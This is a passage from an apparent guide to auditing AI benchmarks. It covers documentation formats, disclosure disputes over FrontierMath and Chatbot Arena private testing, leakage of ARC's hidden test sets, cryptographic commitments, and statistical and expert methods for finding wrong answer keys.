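If the paper reports one score per model and the other documents add nothing, the entry gets 0. That 0 could have several explanations. The creators may never have repeated a run, or they may have run each model five times and published only the average. The benchmark may also be deterministic, in which case one more sentence in the paper saying so would have raised the entry's score from 0 to 15.

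The auditor should record the evidence beside the score: "This gets 0 points. We searched the paper, both appendices and the repository on 3 December and found no repeated runs or error estimates. We still need to ask the creators whether they made any." If the repository turns out to contain five runs with scores of 86.4, 87.1, 87.3, 86.8 and 87.4, the auditor can calculate a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The entry would still get 0 on a strict reading, because the creators never reported the variation, but users would have much less reason to worry about that variation.

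BetterBench's submission instructions ask developers for similar evidence, with a justification of about one sentence for each item and a page number, or a quotation and link. But developers can still answer "yes" on the basis of a promise. When the team filled in the checklist for BetterBench itself, it answered "yes" to having a requirements file and an automatic check that the code works, and explained that it would include both when it released the code.

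### Standard formats for reporting

This work would be easier if evaluators published the same facts in the same format. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes one such format, Every Eval Ever, which stores results from different harnesses as uniform records. Contributors can leave fields blank because the designers prefer an incomplete record to none.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine these records with information about benchmarks and models. They based the format on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with practitioners, of which there were 10 according to the abstract and 12 according to the main text. Each card traces a score to the exact tasks and metric behind it. A claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH", for example, turns out to refer to a subset of a smaller version called MATH-500. The card then gives four signals:

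- Reproducibility: did the evaluator publish the settings that someone would need to run the test again?
- Completeness: how many of 28 fields about the benchmark have an entry?
- Provenance: did the model's developer or an outside party report the score?
- Comparability: do scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between setups or evaluators?

The comparability threshold is the same for every benchmark, so chance alone can trigger it on a small benchmark. The completeness signal counts entries but doesn't measure the quality of the practice behind each one.

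The team applied the format to about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, most often the limit on response length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the threshold.

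The median benchmark was only 10.7% complete, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. This figure shows how little a reader can learn from the collected records, but it probably overstates how little the benchmarks' creators wrote down. The automated system matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a detailed description, so the median benchmark may well be one for which it found none, even if a paper describes it well. In addition, one of the fields that was always blank, on whether a benchmark is still in use, accepts only voluntary entries in this new format.

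The difference between developers and outside evaluators is harder to attribute to other causes. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose Audit Cards, a similar format for reports on AI models. Auditors should report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. A benchmark auditor could use most of this format.

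The team scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each of these nine points, and the average was 0.86. The lowest averages were for how the auditors were selected and paid (0.15) and for access and resources (0.35). No report specified what would make its findings obsolete. These scores measure only how thoroughly people reported their work, so an auditor who states that nobody reviewed a report, and explains why, can get full marks for review.

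BetterBench, Evaluation Cards and Audit Cards share an author, Anka Reuel, so their agreement on what to report is weaker support than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score wherever it is published. It would cover how the tasks were reviewed and what was removed, which unstated requirements the software tests enforce, what the creators did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a score for those alone.

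Ganhotra's main example is the pair of programming benchmarks that OpenAI recommended and later disowned. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, but it did not publish a label for each task. By then the leading model had scored 80.3% on those tasks. Without the labels, outsiders can calculate only a range for its score on the sound tasks. The score is 72% (50.3 of every 70) if the model passed every broken task, and 100% if it failed only broken ones. Anyone with the labels and the model's result on each task could calculate the exact figure.

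Disclosure may change behaviour less than Ganhotra hopes. In April 2026, OpenAI advertised a SWE-Bench Pro score in a launch announcement, even though it added a footnote about evidence of memorisation. A buyer who sees the score in a sales presentation may never see what was disclosed. Disclosure would still help auditors a great deal, because they could check a published list of rejected tasks instead of starting again.

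Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks too. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark but did not disclose what the benchmark contained or how anyone had vetted it, so nobody outside the company can check the score.

### The limits of good documentation

A benchmark can be well documented and still be a bad test. None of BetterBench's 46 practices requires the reviewer to solve a task and compare the result with the answer key. The pencil benchmark could get full marks for its licence, quick-start guide, code comments and contact details even with 40 wrong answers in the key. The BetterBench team says that judging construct validity would take experts in each field and was beyond the scope of their work. Every practice within a stage counts equally, so developers can raise their average by doing the easy ones first. The team replies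 that a benchmark with the easy improvements is still better than one with none. That is true, but the higher score may give a buyer false confidence.

Poor documentation is more informative, because it limits what anyone can verify. If the annotation instructions are missing, an outsider can't tell whether a strange answer is a worker's mistake or follows a rule the creators intended. Missing instructions justify a low rating on transparency, but the auditor still has to test the answers before calling them wrong.

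A paper may also describe a benchmark's first release while the leaderboard mixes scores from several later ones. Liu recommends that maintainers state which version of the grader produced each score and publish the effect of regrading old results. If maintainers don't state the version, an auditor can sometimes infer it from the dates in the repository, but should treat it as a guess until they can confirm it with a log.

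### Openness against secrecy

An outsider who wants to reproduce a result needs the tasks, the answers and the grader, but publishing them risks contamination. BetterBench tries to accommodate both concerns by letting benchmark creators get full marks for data access without making the data public, as long as evaluators can still use it, for example through private hosting.

Benchmark creators who publish their tasks can add a unique marker string to every file so that developers can filter the files out of training data, or they can encrypt the files and publish the key. Encryption stops ordinary web crawlers, but anyone who wants to read the tasks can use the key. The marker string works only if developers cooperate, and BetterBench acknowledges that benchmark creators cannot enforce this.

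Full secrecy also has drawbacks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that proprietary tests limit access and depend on their owners' continued goodwill to stay relevant. But creators can keep the live tasks private and still publish the annotation instructions, a few retired tasks, the error rate reviewers found and the number of tasks removed. An auditor can learn a lot from these, although the error rate remains the creators' own claim until someone independent examines the tasks.

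Cryptography may reduce how much the owners of models and benchmarks have to trust each other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to benchmark proprietary models. In principle, such an environment can run a private model on private tasks without revealing either to the other's owner. This would keep the tasks from leaking during the test, but somebody would still have to read them to check that the questions are clear and the answers correct.

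## Finding out what only the operators know

An outsider can read everything a benchmark's creators have published and still not know who paid for it or who has a copy of the answers. The operators usually know, so an auditor asks them and then has to decide how far to believe their replies.

### Five facts that outsiders rarely see

Suppose a model scores 87% on the pencil benchmark. Each of these answers from the operators would change what the 87% means:

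| Question | Possible answer | What it does to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the benchmark? | The model's developer | The operators had a reason to choose tasks or settings that suit the model |
| Who has the tasks and answers? | One developer has both | That developer could prepare for the test and its rivals could not |
| How often did developers run the test? | One ran it 40 times before release | The 87% is the best of 40 attempts, so some of it is luck or tuning to this test |
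| Which results went unpublished? | Three lower scores for the same model | The leaderboard shows only the success |
| How did the annotators work? | They drafted answers with a chatbot | Models that make the same mistakes as the chatbot gain marks |

The auditor should ask separately whether a company paid for the benchmark and whether it saw the tasks, because either can happen without the other.

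The operators may not know the answer to the last question. McGregor and colleagues point out that paid workers can use language models without telling the benchmark's creators, and that the effect on scores is often unknown until someone runs an experiment. For example, they suggest comparing models that may have helped write the tasks with models that did not, and dropping the machine-written tasks if the first group has an unfair advantage.

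### FrontierMath: who paid and who had the answers

FrontierMath shows how much these facts can matter and how slowly they can come out. Epoch AI built the mathematics benchmark with funding from OpenAI, after a pilot paid for by the investor Nat Friedman. The main source for what followed is *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which Epoch AI published after criticism.

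- November 2024: Epoch AI announced the benchmark. Its agreement with OpenAI required permission before it could publicly disclose the company's involvement. It had asked for permission but did not yet have it.
- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of just over 25%, when earlier models had scored under 2%. Epoch AI had received permission shortly before, and thanked OpenAI for its support in the fifth version of the FrontierMath paper. It did not explain who owned the problems or could see them.
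- January 2025: One of Epoch AI's contractors complained online that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, as Meyer reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (2025). Besiroglu added that there was "a verbal agreement" not to use them in training.
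- Late January 2025: Epoch AI published its clarification. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned all of them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50.
- June 2026: Epoch AI released a corrected version with 338 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses OpenAI's funding and its "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark".

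The holdout set needs its own timeline because accounts of it conflict. Besiroglu's apology described it as already enabling Epoch AI to verify results independently. But the forum post *bruce's shortform* cites a statement by Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, that the set did not exist yet. The clarification described it as still being finalised. Nobody could therefore have used it to check o3's score in December.

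According to an unofficial version history on systems-analysis.ru, the 300 problems were completed on 28 February 2025, but this doesn't establish that the holdout was also ready by then. Epoch AI refers readers to a separate conflict-of-interest statement for details of OpenAI's access to the 2026 version. An auditor would want to ask Epoch AI how many of the 338 problems are now in the holdout and whether OpenAI has received solutions to any of them.

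The planned holdout was also weaker than the word suggests, because OpenAI would receive the problem statements. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that this ruled out the obvious test of giving the model problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is valid, since a company with the statements can pay mathematicians to solve them or prepare its model for the topics, but withholding the solutions still stops it from copying the answers.

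Epoch AI confirmed the funding, the ownership, the access and the need for permission. It acknowledged that many contributors had not known the details, and conceded that the agreement had never barred it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

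Critics made stronger claims. Romer wrote that OpenAI "secretly controlled" the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's freedom to publish. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI deliberately structured its presentation of o3 to look closer to human-level AI than it was, but this is an inference about motive. The confirmed facts don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, publicly denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all.

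McAleese's denial covers more than the verbal agreement did. A developer can keep a promise not to train on a set of problems but still test 20 versions of a model on them and release the best. The auditor should therefore ask what a developer may do with the problems, not only whether it may train on them.

Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (April 2025) that Epoch AI's own test of o3 had produced a different result from OpenAI's. This isn't good evidence of cheating either, because OpenAI had apparently used an earlier set of 180 problems and the two tests may have differed in other ways. But the confirmed facts do undermine the comparison with other companies' models, since OpenAI had access that its rivals lacked.

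### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, outsiders could not see how often developers ran the test or which results they left unpublished. A visitor to the site types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beats whom. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their battles, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

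In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated what happened before models reached the public leaderboard. Several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and they disclose this. They became suspicious in 2024 when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than commercial rivals.

The team combined records of about two million battles, mostly from data that Arena had already released, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It could not identify private variants from the released data. These are unreleased models that developers enter under made-up names, and only the developer receives the results. To find them, the team collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including responses in which models identified themselves. This method could misattribute a variant, and it would miss any that did not appear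 in the collected battles.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Including Arena's separate image leaderboard would add 16 for Meta. The paper found none from academic laboratories. The abstract of the NeurIPS version keeps the figure of 27 but no longer names Meta.

Access to data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from battles and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Developers can train on the prompts that visitors send to their models. When the team raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the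 result is weak evidence of how people would vote. That objection is fair, but developers still gain an advantage from seeing what voters ask.

#### How much private testing raises a score

A developer that enters several variants and publishes only the best gains in two ways. First, even if all the variants are equally good, chance will push some scores above the true value, and the developer keeps the highest. Second, one variant may suit Arena's voters better than the rest.

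The size of the effect from luck is disputed, and the paper is inconsistent about its simulation. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena's operators objected in their technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the result. The main text now describes a simulation with the Bradley-Terry method, so the summary box is probably left over from an earlier draft.

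In its general response, Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, about 14 points. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would on average score a little over two standard errors too high. The gain fades as new votes come in after release.

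Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance alone.

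Arena sees nothing wrong with the second kind of gain, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence is reasonable if the developer then releases the model it tested and every developer knows it can do the same. The first condition had already failed once, with Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

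On the second condition, Arena said its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. But in the same response, it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not say this explicitly.

Another dispute was mostly about labels. Arena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models gives about 39%. Both sides agreed that developers tested variants whose scores never became public, which is the most important fact for an audit.

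#### What Arena changed

The operators tightened their rules in stages. In May 2025 LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The site also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had all but disappeared from battles, when only 47 were officially listed as retired.

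By April 2026, Arena treated any score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Previously, it had done so only for developers with more than ten variants. A developer that wants its score listed before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The policy on sharing data became vaguer. In the 2025 version, Arena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, while the 2026 version refers to releasing "a fraction of the data".

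Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to make two bigger changes: publish every result, including those for private variants, and set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Its policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test multiple variants and receive the results privately. An auditor interpreting an Arena score should still ask how many variants the developer entered.

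### Ten thousand scores from ARC's private tasks

In *ARC Prize 2024*, ARC-AGI's organisers (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) also volunteered that four competitions had used the same private set of 100 puzzles, and that competitors had received on the order of 10,000 scores from it. They called this "a significant risk of overfitting", meaning that systems could become good at these particular puzzles and not at puzzles in general.

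A test can leak through its reported scores even when nobody outside has seen it. Suppose the operators of the pencil benchmark hide the answer key but report a score after every submission. A developer changes one answer from 2 to 3 and submits again. If the number of correct answers rises from 870 to 871, the hidden answer is 3. ARC's competitors could not do this so directly, because their software worked offline on puzzles they never saw, but they could keep whichever changes raised the score. Some of those changes would help only on these 100 puzzles. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how to run such competitions, cites a proof by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that developers can overfit a private test in this way.

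Luck can also raise the top score. If 100 entries each solved 40% of such puzzles in the long run and their errors were independent, the best would score about 52% on a test of 100 puzzles, because each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The effect is smaller in practice because real entries share methods.

The total of 10,000 is approximate. The 2024 competition alone drew 17,789 entries, though some may have failed to produce a score. A total also doesn't show how the scores were distributed among teams, and one team that receives 1,000 scores can learn far more than 1,000 teams that receive one each. An auditor should therefore ask how many scores each team received.

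Chollet and colleagues warned of a risk of inflated scores but did not claim to have found any. McGregor and colleagues overstate this warning when they write that Chollet and colleagues suggested ARC "is now overfit". Auditors should quote what developers admit about a benchmark's weaknesses as exactly as they quote favorable claims.

To fix this, the organisers stopped using the same puzzles for feedback and for final results. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for the new version of the benchmark. Under the published rules (ARC Prize, 2025), competitors saw live scores on the first set, and the organisers scored the second only once, after the competition closed. Competitors could therefore learn about the first set from that year's 15,154 entries, but not much about the second. For the next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) makes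 hidden tasks the main basis for evaluation and restricts the most secret set to "a very limited number of partners".

### Whether to take the operators' word

ARC's organisers volunteered a weakness, but most of what operators tell an auditor is more flattering. BenchRisk still accepts creators' statements about their own practices without proof. McGregor and colleagues defend this by arguing that a research paper by the creators is no stronger evidence of a practice than their direct statement.

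Asking a benchmark's creators who has access to its answers is useful, even though readers must take their word for the reply. The same is true of a paper, because peer reviewers do not inspect the creators' access records. FrontierMath's paper went through four versions without mentioning OpenAI's support. An author can leave a subject out of a paper without writing anything false, but a direct question such as "Does any AI company have the answers?" is much harder to avoid.

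Outsiders also make mistakes when they work from documents. Five members of the BenchRisk team separately judged which of 196 protective practices the creators of BBQ, a test of social bias, had adopted. At least one person disagreed with the others on 79 of them. The creators could presumably have settled many of these disagreements in a few minutes.

Even if a creator's assertion is as strong as a paper, both may be weak evidence. BenchRisk awards points for every safeguard that creators claim, so if nobody checks the claims, a creator who admits to a leak ranks below one who hides it. A contractor may also have kept a copy of the answers without telling the creators. And a contract can prevent creators from answering truthfully, as Epoch AI's would have done if someone had publicly asked in November 2024 who was paying for its benchmark.

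BenchRisk plans one protection against this. Benchmark creators will have to affirm that nothing they did later has undone a safeguard. McGregor and colleagues give the example of sharing the data with a paying partner. Creators who hide such an arrangement would then have to make a false statement, which is more damaging than silence if it is discovered. But someone still has to discover it, and in FrontierMath's case the details emerged because a contractor complained.

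A sensible auditor would use unsupported statements but not fully trust them. How much to trust a statement depends on whether the person was in a position to know, what they gain if the auditor believes them, and how likely anyone is to discover a lie. Suppose a company that sells access to its benchmark says, "We have never shared the answers." The company benefits if the auditor believes this, and a lie is unlikely to be discovered. The auditor can record the statement as the company's assertion and ask for evidence.

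### Making private facts checkable

The simplest backing is a signed statement. It should specify who had access, to what, between which dates and for which uses, because it is hard to show that someone has broken a vague promise. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI, requires companies to agree not to retain any data when it tests their models, and says that it may remove results or ban a company that breaks its policy. A signed statement can still be false, but it gives the auditor exact words to compare with later evidence, which a verbal agreement does not.

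Access logs are better evidence because a computer records each event as it happens, before anyone knows which facts will matter. On the pencil benchmark, a log might show that an account belonging to a developer opened the answer file on 3 March, two months before that developer's model topped the leaderboard. For private testing, the equivalent log would list every run with its date, model and score. But logs cover only the systems that keep them. If an employee downloads the file and emails it to a friend, the log shows only the employee's legitimate download. Operators can also delete entries, so the auditor should compare the log with invoices, contracts and the developer's own records of its runs.

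Operators may refuse to publish such records because they contain trade secrets or personal data. An independent reviewer can instead read the records in confidence and publish only the conclusion. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, who sees only what the operators provide. The scope of the review also limits what it can show. For example, three academics review ARC Prize's policy and general approach but do not check every result, so their approval is not evidence that a particular score is right. A reviewer should also agree with the operators in advance that they cannot veto the conclusion, since a confidentiality agreement could otherwise keep it secret.

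A third party can hold the answers, run the tests and return only the scores. Readers then don't need to trust the benchmark's funder, but they do need to trust the third party, which may have its own interests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluation by private organisations, including Scale AI, which also supplies training data to developers. Recusal rules help a little. ARC Prize's staff and board members must disclose any stake in a company whose models they test and stay out of decisions about that company.

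Even an honest holder of private tasks has to show them to the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the tasks pass through them, and ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time despite its agreements. The holder could run the model on its own computers, but then the developer has to hand over the model. Reporting many scores also leaks information, no matter who holds the answers.

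Cryptographic commitments address the narrower risk that operators might change the tasks or answers after seeing the results. The operators put the complete answer key in a file, add a long random number, and run the file through a hash function. This produces a short code that would change completely if anyone altered a single character. They publish the code before testing begins. Later they show the file to an auditor, who runs the same function and checks that the codes match. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short file, such as one containing only the answer "3", and confirm the guess by computing its code.

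A matching code shows that the file is the one the operators committed to, but not whether the answers were correct or who had read them. Dishonest operators could commit to several keys and later reveal the one that suits them, unless they have to publish every commitment in one place. The same technique can protect a log of test runs if the operators publish a new code each week. They could not then delete a bad result from an earlier week without being detected, although they could have left it out of the log from the start.

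If the operators refuse to provide any of this, the auditor should record the question, the date and the refusal, and give no credit for the safeguard. BenchRisk starts from a similar worst case, in which every failure is certain until the creators have done something to prevent it. A contract may restrict what the operators can say, so a refusal is not evidence of misconduct. The auditor can ask whether such a contract exists and report the answer.

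## Checking questions and answer keys

A cryptographic code can show that nobody has altered an answer key, but not that the key was correct to begin with. To check that, reviewers have to solve the tasks again. This works best for tasks with a fixed answer, such as a number or one of four options, because reviewers can compare their answers directly with the key.

### How experts review a task

An auditor draws a random sample of tasks and finds at least two people who know the subject. A careful adult can review the pencil benchmark, but a medical benchmark needs doctors. The review then goes as follows:

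1. Each expert solves the task alone, without seeing the key, the models' responses or the other expert's answer.
2. The expert records an answer and any assumption behind it, or explains why the question has no clear answer.
3. The auditor compares both answers with the key. If all three agree, the task passes.
4. If they differ, the experts read the key and each other's reasoning and try to agree. A third expert decides if they can't.
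5. The auditor classifies any fault and keeps the experts' original answers on file.

Hiding the answer key from reviewers matters because a reviewer who has already seen the listed answer will tend to look for a reading of the question that makes it correct. But blind review sometimes takes too long. According to Epoch AI, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Reviewers of such a benchmark may have to read the author's solution instead, and can then make the same mistake as the author.

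Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, the research behind the Stanford HAI account, give examples of the main kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key to a medical question has blood lactate falling during intense exercise, when it rises | Correct the key |
| Ambiguous question | A question asks for the "second most common" of something that varies by place and year | Add the missing detail |
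| Several valid answers | Some questions about drugs and infections have options so similar that doctors could defend more than one | Accept every valid answer, or rewrite the options |
| No valid answer | A Thai passage contains seven nouns, but scanning software turned the option "7" into "3" | Restore the option |

A question can have more than one right answer because it is ambiguous, with a different answer for each reading, or because several answers are valid under a single reading. An auditor who corrects the answer key can regrade stored responses, but rewording a question requires running the models again.

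### Estimating the error rate

Suppose an auditor reviews 200 random tasks from the pencil benchmark and finds that 8 are faulty. The estimated error rate is 4%, but another 200 tasks would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor should report an interval. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of faulty tasks in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is 2.0% to 7.7%. If the auditor had found no faulty tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9%.

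The best-known review of this kind is MMLU-Redux, introduced in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). Reviewers checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found errors in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions. That share is not a good estimate for the whole benchmark, because some subjects contain far more questions than others. Using stratified sampling, which weights each subject by its size, the team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

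Models fail faulty tasks much more often than sound ones, so a sample of failed tasks gives a much higher fault rate than a sample of the whole benchmark. In the earlier example, a model failed 130 of the 1,000 pencil tasks, and the auditor found that 40 of those responses were correct. Those 40 tasks are 31% of the failures but only 4% of the benchmark.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measures this effect on VQA v2, a set of questions about images, each answered by ten people. The paper's stricter threshold counts an official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten gave it. That applies to 13% of all questions and 53% of those that every model failed, so an auditor who looked only at these failures would overstate the overall rate of disputed answers about fourfold.

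Sampling the 870 passed tasks as well gives a better estimate of the error rate than dividing the 40 known faults by 1,000, because the passed tasks may contain more faults. If 1 of 100 sampled tasks is faulty, the estimate is about 9 faults among the 870, for a total of 49 and an error rate of 4.9%. The interval runs from 4.2% to 8.7%, and all of the uncertainty comes from the passed tasks that nobody reviewed.

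Reviewing failures is still an efficient way to find faults to fix, and auditors have more selective methods to decide which tasks to read first.

### Suspicious patterns in the scores

Truong and colleagues look for tasks on which better models do worse. They start from an assumption behind most leaderboards, which is that a model's total score captures everything the benchmark shows about its ability. If that is true, and a model's results on different tasks are independent once its ability is fixed, then a single ability lies behind all the results. The chance of passing a task follows the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

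P(model i passes task j) = 1 / (1 + exp(zⱼ − θᵢ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes it half the time, and greater ability raises the chance of passing every task. Models that pass one task should therefore be at least as likely to pass any other task as models that fail the first. The team uses three statistics to find tasks that break this rule. In each, Xⱼ is 1 if a model passed task j and 0 if it failed.

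- **Item-total correlation** is the correlation between results on the task and the total scores S: rⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, S) / (σ(Xⱼ) × σ(S)).
- **Average tetrachoric correlation** compares the task with every other task k. The auditor counts the models that passed both (a), only j (b), only k (c) and neither (d). The tetrachoric correlation treats each pass or fail as a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale and estimates how closely the two scales are related. Its sign is the sign of ad − bc.
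- **Scalability** compares the task's covariances with what chance would produce. It is proportional to Σₖ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) / √(Σₖ Var(Xⱼ)Var(Xₖ)), summed over all the other tasks.

None of the three should be negative for a sound task. Suppose ten models take the pencil benchmark, and the answer key for the question about boxes has 2 instead of 3. The five strong models answer 3 and fail. Four of the five weak models round down, answer 2 and pass. On a sound task, all the strong models pass, along with one of those four weak ones. Then one model passes both tasks (a = 1), three pass only the question about boxes (b = 3), five pass only the sound task (c = 5) and one fails both (d = 1). So ad − bc = −14, and the question about boxes looks suspicious.

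The team applied the method to stored results from nine benchmarks, with 40 to 91 models on each. The benchmarks covered mathematics, medicine, Thai exams, general knowledge and AI safety. Reviewers inspected the 50 tasks on each benchmark with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 tasks (84%).

That figure applies only to the flagged tasks, and it needs to be compared with the fault rate in a random sample. On GSM8K, the team found faults in about 30 of the first 100 questions, counting grading errors, so a random sample would also have turned up many. About 28 of those 30 faults were in the grader, which accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The statistics can flag a question because of a fault at any step from the question to its score, so the reviewer has to work out where the fault is.

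Reviewers' expertise also varied. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, while one of AIR-Bench's authors checked that benchmark. The team checked OpenbookQA and five MMLU subjects against public sources such as Wikipedia.

The single-ability assumption is only an approximation. A sound question can correlate negatively with the others if it needs a different skill, as Truong and colleagues show by extending the formula to several abilities. For example, a Thai question in a mostly English benchmark might look faulty if the models that are best at Thai are weak at everything else. Zhu found that a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores, so the assumption is reasonable enough for choosing which tasks to inspect, but not for deleting tasks automatically.

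The method also needs results from many varied models. The team recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. The method can't assess tasks that every model failed, which are some of the most suspicious, because their results have no variation to correlate.

### When strong models agree against the key

Agreement among models can help auditors check questions and answer keys. If a dozen strong models from competing companies all choose option C and the key lists B, an auditor has good reason to check the key.

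In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to check the answer keys for 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option from the models on the other.

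One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and GDP. The answer in the key is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models' answer is correct because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

At least 91% of the disputed keys were therefore wrong, so reviewers spent little time on correct ones. But the method missed most of the wrong keys that experts had already found. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 (40%) of the originals. If the method finds the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed cases imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. This estimate is rough because the errors that experts found may have been easier or harder for models to spot than the rest.

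#### Shared mistakes

Agreement among models is good evidence against a key only if the models are likely to be right about the question. Most of MMLU is easy for current models, but their agreement is less reliable on harder tests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. Between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers contradicted the official key on three standard tests, and 79% did on MedXpertQA, a much harder one. Some of these answers may be right, because the official keys have errors too, but an auditor who overruled the MedXpertQA key whenever the answers agreed would probably add far more errors than they fixed.

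Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines MMStar, a test of image understanding. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling the answers between questions. Three models unanimously disagreed with the key on 134 of 1,500 questions, which the paper sensibly treats as candidates for review rather than as errors.

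Models sometimes make the same mistake because they share a habit. In an example from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. An auditor would need to read the question to decide whether the error was in the models' answers or in the question. If the question did not ask for the energy per gram, it is ambiguous.

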